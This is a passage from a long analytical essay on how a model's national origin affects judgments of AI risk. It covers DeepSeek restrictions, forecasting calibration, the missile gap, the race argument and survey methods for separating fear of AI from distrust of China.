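Open-weight models make "origin" hard to apply, because the same Chinese model can reach people through its maker's app, on their employer's own server, or inside a product with a Western name. DeepSeek offers R1 through its own app. Amazon Web Services hosts a version for its customers and told ChinaFile that it does not share their data with model providers. The American company Perplexity released a version that it said it had modified to remove censorship and pro-Beijing bias.

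| | Maker's app | Own server | Western product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the messages | The maker, and through it Beijing | The owner of the server | The reseller, and its government |
| Slanted answers | Strongest, since the app also deletes answers as it writes them | Weaker, but some slant remains | Depends on whether the reseller has retrained the model |
| Filters against misuse | The maker can add them and ban users | Only what the owner adds | The reseller can add them |
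| Who can withdraw it | The maker or Beijing | Nobody outside | The reseller |

People who judge an AI system by its label can worry too much or too little. If they see "Chinese model" on a server with no outside connection, they worry about surveillance that cannot happen. The faults that came from training are still there, so the owner has to test the model and limit what it can reach, but any agent needs those precautions. People who see a familiar Western name on a shopping assistant built on a resold model don't worry, although the assistant may have the same weaknesses.

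The committee's investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. They found that such use is widespread in the American economy and hard to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. People then don't see the model's national origin in the very cases where knowing it would give them some information about the danger.

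If the American agencies are right about the extraction of answers from American models, some Chinese models also learned part of their behaviour from American ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal copy, in this sense, of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Such a model would be Chinese in its ownership and censorship but partly American in its skills, so a single country label could not describe it.

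A Western company that resells a Chinese model can run the weights on its own servers or pass its customers' requests to the Chinese developer's online service. The two products might have the same name, design and answers, but with the second, customers' messages go to China.

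## Calibrated reasoning by the public and by policymakers

Customers of a reseller may be unable to find out whether their messages go to China, but they can still estimate how likely it is. Most people who argue about dangerous AI don't give such estimates. An official who warns that a foreign model might contain malware could mean a 1% or a 60% chance, so nobody can check afterwards whether the official was right.

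Judgments are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they turn out right. If someone calls a hundred events 70% likely, about seventy of them should happen.

### Scoring a comparison

"DeepSeek is more dangerous than ChatGPT" is too vague to score. A better claim names two systems, a harm and a date, for example that DeepSeek is more likely than ChatGPT to leak a million users' conversations by the end of 2027. Even this claim is hard to check, because people can observe leaks but not likelihoods. If only ChatGPT leaks, DeepSeek may still have been more likely to.

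One solution is to give each system its own probability. Suppose a forecaster gives DeepSeek a 10% chance of such a leak and ChatGPT 4% (invented figures), and the two leaks are independent. The chance that only DeepSeek leaks is 0.10 × 0.96, or 9.6%, and the chance that only ChatGPT does is 0.04 × 0.90, or 3.6%. If exactly one leaks, the forecaster should be 9.6/13.2, or about 73%, sure that it will be DeepSeek, and that forecast can turn out right or wrong.

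The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, scores a forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The last column assumes a hundred similar pairs of systems, and that the suspected system is the one that leaks in 73 of them.

| Forecast that DeepSeek will be the one | Score if it is DeepSeek | Score if it is ChatGPT | Average over 100 such pairs |
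|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The person who says 95% usually suspects the right system but scores no better than someone who tosses a coin, because each confident miss lowers the score so much.

The rule can score a forecast only if an event occurs. With the forecaster's figures, there is an 86% chance that neither system leaks, so most such forecasts would never get a score. Scoring is practical for hijacking rates or slanted answers, where testers can produce hundreds of results in a week. For the risk that an AI system helps someone cause an epidemic, the rule gives no score until the epidemic has happened, which is too late to be useful.

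### How officials read an adversary

Officials may not be better calibrated than the public, even though they have intelligence reports and staff. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades and found that they did little better than simple rules that projected the recent past forward.

Research on national power suggests that officials of a strong country could overestimate a threat. In July 2021 a researcher asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually attacking. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that a strike had a 90% chance of stopping the neighbour's nuclear programme. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10% chance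 of stopping it. The first group saw the neighbour as slightly more threatening, though the chance of attack was the same.

A larger experiment with 1,434 American adults in 2024 had the same result. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people trust their gut, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect. One measure of gut thinking was whether people agreed that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later, and someone who has just read that a strike has a 90% chance of success has a good reason to agree. Another experiment tested gut thinking more directly by hurrying some Americans as they read about a future crisis over Taiwan. The hurried group was more likely to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions. This shows that haste raises perceived threat, but it doesn't show that power makes people hasty.

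The evidence on officials is correlational. The link between rising power and perceived threat among Russian elites comes from interviews with 245 people in Moscow in 2020, including legislators, security officials and executives of state companies, and it held after accounting for ruling party membership. But a person who believes the government's story that Russia is recovering and the West resents it would report both the power and the threat, without either causing the other. A computer analysis of 142 million words of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War also found that words for American strength were more closely associated with words for enemy hostility than words for American weakness were. The strength words, however, included "able" and "capacity", which appear in almost any memo about a military problem.

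These findings conflict with the laboratory experiments by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, in which people on the weaker side saw more threat. The newer experiments are larger, but they varied a country's power and its chance of a successful strike together, so they do not resolve the conflict.

Officials also differ among themselves in how they judge adversaries. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares how British leaders read Nazi Germany in the 1930s with how the Carter and Reagan administrations read the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side, while intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in 1938 believing he could trust him, and Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him. Chamberlain was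 disastrously wrong and Reagan was largely right, so personal impressions are hard to rely on. Weapon counts measure a country's ability but not its intent. Similarly, an agency that tracks the benchmark scores of Chinese AI models still has to guess how China intends to use the models.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested such a missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket that October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could field 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

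By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had.

Part of the mistake was that the public debate treated the 1958 estimate as a forecast of what Soviet factories would produce, when it described what they could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this mistake by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. Someone who had written down a probability for 500 missiles by 1962 would have had to decide how much of it rested on Soviet ability and how much on Soviet plans, about which Americans knew very little. Few officials had a reason to try, because the air force wanted more missiles and underestimating an enemy hurts a politician more than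 overestimating it.

### What governments did about DeepSeek

Governments have published their reasons for restricting DeepSeek since January 2025, which allows a similar check on official reasoning. Insurance Journal (2026) lists measures in nearly a dozen countries, and AFP's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* covers the first weeks. The table shows a selection.

| Who and when | Stated reason | Did the same approach reach other systems? | Result |
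|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator, January 2025 | Too little information about the use of personal data | Yes, it briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 | Block until DeepSeek fixes the problems |
| India's finance ministry, February 2025 | Confidential government documents | Yes, it named ChatGPT too | Staff asked to avoid both |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, February 2025 | Neglect of some privacy rules | The rules cover other apps | New downloads stopped, then resumed in late April |
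| Taiwan, February 2025 | A Chinese product, censorship, data reaching China | None named | Ban in government departments |
| Netherlands, by July 2025 | Policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme | Apps from other such countries, presumably | Ban for civil servants |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Chinese access to data, security flaws, weak safeguards | None named | Ban on state devices and networks |
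| US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), July 2026 | Data reaching China, possible malware | None named | Removal from civilian agencies |

Most of these measures address the risk of data reaching a government, and a system's origin is good evidence of that risk. Italy's regulator acted partly because DeepSeek did not cooperate, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, and a company from any country could face action for the same reason. South Korea's measure, which ended within about ten weeks, was the easiest to satisfy because the regulator had named faults that DeepSeek could correct. Taiwan objected that DeepSeek is a Chinese product, which the company cannot correct.

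The reason for the Dutch policy, taken literally, would also apply to the United States, which has a large offensive cyber programme. The policy makes sense only if it concerns programmes aimed at the Netherlands, in which case it is a judgment about hostile states, not chatbots.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the governor cited both possible Chinese access to user data and studies that found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak and bad at blocking harmful prompts. Showing that these faults make DeepSeek more dangerous than American models requires running the same tests on those models. CAISI published that comparison seven months later, and DeepSeek did much worse. The governor's suspicion was right, but the order came before the best evidence for it.

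The Italian Competition Authority came closer to treating a harm the same way regardless of the company's nationality. It investigated DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the Turkish-made NOVA AI over hallucinations (inaccurate or misleading content that a model generates). By the end of April 2026, all three companies had agreed to warn users more clearly, and DeepSeek had also agreed to invest in technology, Reuters reported. No American company was among them, so the case does not show whether the authority would treat DeepSeek and ChatGPT alike.

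In the United States, restrictions on DeepSeek have spread from single agencies and states to most of the federal government. In early 2025, the executive branch led the response in Texas, New York and Virginia, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A defence law passed in December 2025 bars the Defense Department from using AI from DeepSeek, the related firm High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The same law keeps DeepSeek off the intelligence agencies' systems.

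DHS then ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July 2026 but became public only in October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, a period that would have ended on 22 September if it began on the order's date. The order does not cover private use, and Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) points out that products other firms have built on DeepSeek will be hard to track.

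DHS has a clear argument against DeepSeek's own app, because the app's servers are in China and officials' prompts could be useful intelligence. To argue against another firm's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, DHS has to rely on its statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It gives no probability and no comparison with American models. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", a complaint that is much fairer about other firms' products than about the app.

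American officials can act against a domestic developer too. In March 2026 they labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out of Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on how the Defense Department could use the model, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026). "Supply-chain risk" therefore covered both a supplier that might spy for a rival and one that would not do everything its customer wanted. Because these dangers are very different, an agency that compared the two labels would learn little about which system was more likely to harm anyone.

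### The race argument

Much American policy on AI rests on an argument with three premises:

- A rival's AI is the gravest danger.
- If we slow down, the rival takes the lead.
- Speed therefore makes us safer.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the public broadly agrees with the goal. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI 6 or higher, and 38% rated it 10.

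RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were not reliably more or less worried about Chinese leadership. The researchers infer that the worry comes from broader views of China, not from fears about AI itself. That is plausible, and if so, teaching people about AI would not change the worry much. But the chart shows a slight upward slope, many people gave the highest possible answer, and familiarity was self-reported. Some people might also worry about China because they know a lot about AI, while others who know nothing about AI worry for different reasons.

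The argument for calling a rival's AI the gravest danger is that a hostile state has both the ability and the intent to do harm. Accidents involve no intent, and criminals have smaller budgets. A government that could find security flaws faster than its enemies could fix them might disable power grids in a war. But "gravest" is a comparison, and people who use the word rarely estimate the size of the other dangers. The best-documented cases of AI agents breaking into real organisations involve American models, and a system that escapes its makers' control could be as dangerous as a hostile state. If the finding about power and threat holds, leaders of a strong country may also overestimate the danger from a rival.

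Whether an American slowdown would give China the lead in AI depends mainly on how much of China's progress comes from the copying that American agencies allege, and public evidence does not settle that. The British estimate that open models trail the frontier by only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks supports the concern. A longer pause could put a Chinese model in front, and nobody could be sure that China would pause too. But if much of China's progress comes from copying, a slowdown would also leave less to copy, and better protection against copying might preserve the lead with fewer drawbacks than speed would.

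People who think speed brings safety argue that the leader can find and fix flaws first, set the standards that others follow, and spend part of the lead on careful testing. A developer six months ahead can delay for three months and stay ahead, which a developer one week ahead cannot do. But speed also leaves less time for testing, and the rival can speed up in response. After the missile gap scare, the United States built more than 1,000 long-range missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction.

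Even someone who thinks a rival's lead would be worse than anything else need not conclude that their own country should race. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful country has a 60% chance of building a powerful AI system first and a 5% chance of disaster if it does. If the rival builds it first, the chance of disaster is 30%. The total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. Racing raises the country's chance of being first to 80%, but the haste raises its own chance of disaster to 12%. The total risk is then 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 30%, or 15.6%. Racing is slightly worse, even though the rival is the greater danger and slowing down helps the rival.

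If the chance of disaster under the rival is 50% instead of 30%, the total risk becomes 23% for caution and 19.6% for racing, so racing is safer. The answer depends on how dangerous the rival's lead would be, the estimate that fear and national feeling are most likely to distort.

### Methods for judging better

One check is to swap the country names in a question and ask it again. In 1948 pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send back the news as they saw it. Of those asked this question first, 36% agreed. Of those first asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, 73% agreed. People evidently noticed that they wanted American reporters to have a right they would otherwise have denied to Communist reporters.

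Swapping the countries in a question about AI can test for national bias, but both countries have to be swapped. "Should American officials use a Chinese chatbot?" becomes "Should Chinese officials use an American one?", and an American who answers no to both is consistent. If only the chatbot's nationality changes, the question becomes whether American officials should use an American chatbot. A different answer to that question isn't evidence of bias, because the messages would go to the officials' own government. More generally, swapping names misleads whenever a system's origin is relevant to its risk. The swap shows that the label affects a person's answer, but whether it should depends on the evidence that a system's origin could lead to the harm in question.

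Testing AI systems without labels prevents bias about their national origin, rather than detecting it afterwards. In a 2017 experiment at a computer science conference, the same papers went to reviewers who could see the authors' names and to reviewers who could not. Those who saw the names were clearly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, leading universities and large companies. Scoring answers from unnamed chatbots protects testers in a similar way, though a model may reveal its origin by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Hiding the label works for testing whether a model can be hijacked, but not for assessing surveillance risk, because the label provides nearly all the information about who could read a user's messages.

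Judging each route to harm separately, before forming an overall view, should keep dislike on one route from affecting judgments of the others. The nearest good evidence is from hiring. In structured interviews, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores each answer. A large review in 2022 found that these scores had a correlation of about 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Nobody seems to have tested the method on AI risk. A person who already dislikes DeepSeek can still mark it down on all six routes, and somebody has to decide how much each route counts. A leak of patient records may matter more to a hospital than slanted answers about Taiwan, while the slanted answers may matter more to a newspaper.

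Imagining the opposite result reduces bias more than trying to be fair. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one supporting each side. Students told to be unbiased still found the study on their own side more convincing. The bias largely disappeared among students who asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Someone reading that a Chinese model resisted 31 hijacking attacks could ask whether they would have trusted the test had the model failed.

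Asking people to consider the opposite can backfire when the opposite is hard to imagine. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because the task felt difficult. People who know little about how Chinese companies test their models may struggle to think of even two reasons to trust those models, and could conclude from this difficulty that there are none.

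Starting from base rates means asking how often something happens in similar cases before looking at the case itself. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015, randomly chosen volunteers received about an hour of training that included base rates. Their Brier scores were roughly 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years. Similar cases are hard to choose for AI systems. Someone estimating the chance that a new Chinese model has weak security could start with DeepSeek's 2025 models, which did very badly, with GLM-5.2, which did much better, or with all open-weight models, whatever their country. Each gives a different starting point, and the oldest results go out of date in less than a year.

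## Survey questions that separate fear of AI from distrust of a country

In the summer of 2026, two pollsters reported nearly opposite results on which country Americans think leads in AI. Pew Research Center found that three people named China for every one who named the United States, while Public First found that two named the United States for every one who named China. The discrepancy matters for judgments of danger because a rival seems more able to do harm when people think it is ahead.

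### Two polls on who leads in AI

| | Pew Research Center | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| When | Interviews 22–28 June 2026 | Results released 15 June 2026 |
| Americans interviewed | 3,488 | About 1,200, if the 15 national samples were equal |
| United States ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | Not offered, it seems |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

Pew Research Center's interviewers asked which country is "more advanced" in developing AI (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Journalists paraphrased Public First's question in different ways. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, described it as about "AI capability and innovation", while Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, wrote of the "dominant AI superpower". Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United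 States at AI*, reports that 25% answered "don't know". Public First's three figures add up to 100, so no share is left for people who think the two countries are level.

The missing "equal" answer can't account for the gap between the two polls. If Pew had left that answer out, the 18% who chose it would have had to answer differently, which could have raised China's 36% but not lowered it to 24%. If all of them had chosen the United States, its share would have reached 30%. Public First's share of unsure respondents was also 8 points lower, and adding those 8 points brings the United States to 38%. The remaining 13 points would have to come from people who told Pew that China was ahead.

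Differences between the samples don't seem large enough either. The margin of error for a sample of 1,200 is about 3 points. A firm that recruits people online may reach more chatbot users than Pew does, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 16% of chatbot users put the United States ahead, and 36% put China ahead, the same as among non-users. Even among men, the most favourable group Pew reported, only 18% put the United States ahead.

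The dates are too close together for a real change of opinion on this scale. News coverage of Public First's result, with headlines about China winning, appeared a week before Pew's interviews and may have influenced a few people.

A 2025 Gallup survey gives some support to Pew's figures. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 12% of Americans thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure. This question is about direction, and a person can think that the United States is ahead of China but losing ground. Still, few Americans chose the answer most flattering to the United States when they could also choose a middle answer or "not sure".

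The remaining differences are the wording, the questions that came earlier in each survey, and how the two firms found their respondents. "Advanced" may make people think of the technology, while "leading" or "dominant" may bring to mind the companies they have heard of, most of which are American. Nobody can tell from these two polls how much each difference contributed. A pollster could test the wording by giving each version to a random half of one sample and keeping everything else the same.

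Unsure answers also affect how people report a poll. The Next Web wrote that a "clear majority" in 11 countries put China ahead. In Canada, one of the 11, 40% chose China and 27% chose the United States, so China led without a majority.

### What people will give up for caution

Polls about slowing AI down also seem to conflict, but here the wording explains more of the difference. The table shows the downside of caution that each pollster described.

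| Pollster and date | Cost of caution in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | None | About 80% | About 20% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | China might take the lead | A majority | A minority |
| Politico, September 2026 | The United States might fall behind | Divided | Divided |
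| Public First, 2024 | Countries like China might take the lead | 35% | 43% |

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News question that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option has no stated drawback. The rapid option ties speed to one reason, so neither option fits a voter who wants fast progress to cure diseases, or one who thinks careful development will keep the United States ahead.

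Gallup asked respondents to choose between keeping rules on safety and data security "even if" AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The tradeoff did not include losing to China. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for independent safety standards.

Support for caution drops when it means losing the lead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 poll that made Americans choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if other countries like China took the lead. Staying at the frontier won by 8 points. The Politico poll shows the same tension within individuals. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents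 were divided over whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant falling behind.

Not every survey fits this pattern. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters in Change Research's survey preferred stricter regulation even when warned that China could take the lead. The difference from Public First's results could reflect a change in opinion, since this survey came two years later, or a difference in wording, since "stricter regulation" may sound milder than slowing down.

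A smaller change of wording can matter too. In September 2026, CBS News and Quinnipiac both asked Americans whether AI development should stop, slow down, stay at its current pace or speed up. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the results. In the CBS poll, 55% said companies should stop or slow down. About a week later, 77% said so in the Quinnipiac poll, which had added that companies would stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". A temporary pause with a purpose is easier to support than an open-ended one, though the two pollsters also recruited people differently.

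People can want both AI safety and a national lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the safety rules. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC had people rate priorities one at a time. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

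Only a forced choice shows which goal people would give up. But it also makes respondents accept that caution means losing the lead, which many people dispute. Someone who thinks China would gain nothing from an American slowdown may choose caution without being any less worried about China.

None of these questions can show whether people who choose speed fear Chinese AI. They may care about jobs or prestige, or dislike coming second to anyone. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting the sample into thirds and naming the rival as China, Japan or "other countries". If far more people chose speed when the rival was China, the extra support would be specific to China. If naming Japan had the same effect, people would be choosing speed to stay ahead of any rival.

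### Results that survive rewording

Some survey findings hold however the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of Americans' general views of AI, expecting the results to depend on the wording. The percentages varied with the wording, but in all five surveys more Americans were negative than positive. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

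The polls that Hendrix collected also found that 55% to 77% of respondents wanted a slower pace of AI or thought it was moving too fast.

Rewording a question probably changes people's answers less when they already hold an opinion. Most Americans have heard a good deal about AI and have some feeling about it, so a new phrase shifts their answers only slightly. Few have a settled view on whether Chinese laboratories are ahead of American ones, which would explain why a third told Pew they were not sure and why results differed so much between the two pollsters. Judgments of a particular foreign chatbot are likely to be closer to these unsettled views, and so more sensitive to wording.

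Roser's comparison covers one country and one broad attitude. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, with more worry in Western ones. Roser's comparison also leaves out attitudes toward foreign systems, so a pollster who knows that Americans are uneasy about AI still wouldn't know whether a Chinese label adds to the unease.

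Repeating the same question also reduces the wording problem, since a flawed question can still show change if its flaws stay the same. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within 2 points of that since. General concern about AI therefore barely changed when DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, which suggests that worry about Chinese systems did not simply spread to all AI.

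### What the question leaves out

Surveys that report fear of "AI" often don't specify what respondents are judging. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The result doesn't show which people the 52% had in mind. In the 2024 survey by Dupont and colleagues, Americans worried more about criminals, terrorists and foreign governments using AI to manipulate people than about domestic politicians doing so. Some of the fear of AI that surveys measure may therefore be distrust of other countries, even when the question mentions none.

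Naming a system creates a different problem, because many people have never heard of it. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked 2,076 registered voters about DeepSeek in mid-February 2025, a few weeks after it had made headlines around the world. Of these voters, 57% had never heard of it and another 26% had heard of it but knew little. For ChatGPT, the figures were 19% and 32%. If the poll had asked all of them which was more dangerous, many would have been judging DeepSeek by little more than its name.

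Some people will give opinions on things they have never heard of. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Later pollsters told some respondents that a Democratic president wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans did, and supporters of each party tended to side with their own. A voter who has never heard of DeepSeek but learns from the question that it is Chinese similarly has little besides that label to judge it by.

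The simplest remedy is to ask people first whether they know the system, and then report the answers of those who do separately. But in February 2025 this would have removed more than half of the voters, and those who remained were probably younger and more interested in technology. A researcher who wants to study the effect of the label itself can instead invent a system, so that respondents know only what the survey provides about it.

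Question order can change answers even when people understand every word, as in the 1948 poll about foreign reporters. People will probably report more worry about DeepSeek if a survey asks about losing the AI race first than if it starts with DeepSeek. Pollsters can randomise the order and compare the two groups' answers.

People can rank two systems one way when they rate each separately and the opposite way when they compare them. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries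 is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

People can react to a country label on its own more easily than they can judge a test score. Someone who reads only that attackers hijacked a Chinese agent in 5% of attempts can't easily tell whether 5% is good, but they already have a reaction to "Chinese". If they also read that the figure for an American agent is 20%, the 5% looks reassuring. Surveys that ask about one system at a time may therefore overstate how much origin would matter in a careful choice between two, although most people encounter these systems one at a time in everyday life.

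### Comparing countries

International surveys add errors of their own. Ipsos (2026) found that, across 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%). They may well have mixed feelings, but Ipsos measures both feelings by asking whether people agree with statements, so some may just tend to agree with any statement.

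The habit of agreeing with survey statements may still inflate some countries' figures, but it can't be the main reason countries differ. If it were, the countries most excited about AI would also be the most nervous. Stanford HAI plotted Ipsos's 2025 results and found no close match between excitement and nervousness. China and Indonesia were the most excited, with fewer than half of respondents nervous, while North American and European countries tended to be less excited and more nervous.

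Survey methods also vary by country. For its 2025 study of trust in regulators, *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, including Japan, Germany and Canada, and face to face in others, such as Brazil, India and Indonesia. People may be more polite about a foreign government when an interviewer is sitting in front of them. The phone countries are mostly rich and the face-to-face countries mostly are not, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher trust in China in some poorer countries comes from the setting. Online surveys remove the interviewer, but in countries such as Nigeria they reach mainly educated people in cities.

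Answers are hard to compare across languages because a word like "dangerous" or "trust" may be stronger in one language than in another. Translators usually check a question by having someone else translate it back, which catches mistakes but not differences in strength. Comparing the gaps between ratings within each country helps with this problem and with differences in how people use rating scales. If Indonesians rate everything 10 points higher than Germans do, the extra 10 points disappear when a researcher subtracts each person's rating of one chatbot from their rating of another.

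Researchers can also have everyone rate the same invented case, which shows how each person uses the scale. Gary King and his colleagues did this in a 2004 study of how much say people felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a ruling party and the Chinese could not. After the researchers adjusted for how people in each country rated the same fictional characters, the order reversed. A survey on AI could, for example, ask people to rate an invented chatbot that gives harmful advice once in a thousand conversations, and researchers could use those answers to adjust their ratings of real systems.

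### Crossing origin with safety record

A better survey would vary a chatbot's country of origin and its safety record separately. Each person reads about one new chatbot. A random half read that a company in their own country made it, and the rest read that a company in a rival country did. Within each group, a random half read that the chatbot has a good safety record, with few incidents and quick repairs, and the others read that it has a poor one. Everyone then rates the chatbot's danger from 0 to 100.

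| Average danger rating | Good record | Poor record | Both records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Rival country | 55 | 70 | 62.5 |
| Both countries | 47.5 | 65 | |

The origin effect is 12.5 points (62.5 − 50), and the record effect is 17.5 points (65 − 47.5). A good record lowers the rating by 20 points for the domestic chatbot but only 15 for the rival's, so people seem to give the rival's record slightly less credit.

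People gave the rival country's chatbot with a poor record a rating of 70. They gave a domestic chatbot with a good record a 40, which is the best estimate here of their unease about any chatbot. Changing the country to the rival adds 15 points, and changing the record from good to poor adds another 15.

This still does not show why origin matters. To find out, researchers can add a second set of people who see everything the first set saw, plus the results of independent safety tests of the chatbot. The results are the same for every version. Two outcomes are possible, again with invented figures:

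| | No test results | Test results, label fades | Test results, label persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin effect | 12.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Record effect | 17.5 | 9 | 9 |

If the origin effect fades once people see the test results, they were probably using the country to guess at something the tests measured. If it persists, affect or identity is the more likely explanation, because knowing more about the chatbot did not change how people felt about its country.

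The record effect is a check on whether people believe the tests, since those who do should rely less on the chatbot's history as well as its label. If neither the record effect nor the label effect fell, people most likely ignored or disbelieved the tests, and researchers could learn very little from the lasting label effect.

Even with that check, a persistent label doesn't prove prejudice, because a security test result isn't evidence about surveillance. Researchers therefore need to ask about each harm separately and show relevant evidence, such as a test result for hijacking and an offline version for surveillance. People may also trust the tester less when the chatbot is foreign, or suspect that the rival company hid the chatbot's faults from the tester.

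If the country label affects judgments less once respondents read test results, either inference or affect could be the reason. Reading more facts can weaken a feeling, as it did for people whom psychologists had conditioned to dislike unfamiliar groups. A survey can separate the two explanations by giving another group the same amount of reading on something irrelevant to safety, such as the chatbot's menu design. If the label's effect shrinks in that group too, the extra reading was responsible and not the test results.

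### How many people the survey needs

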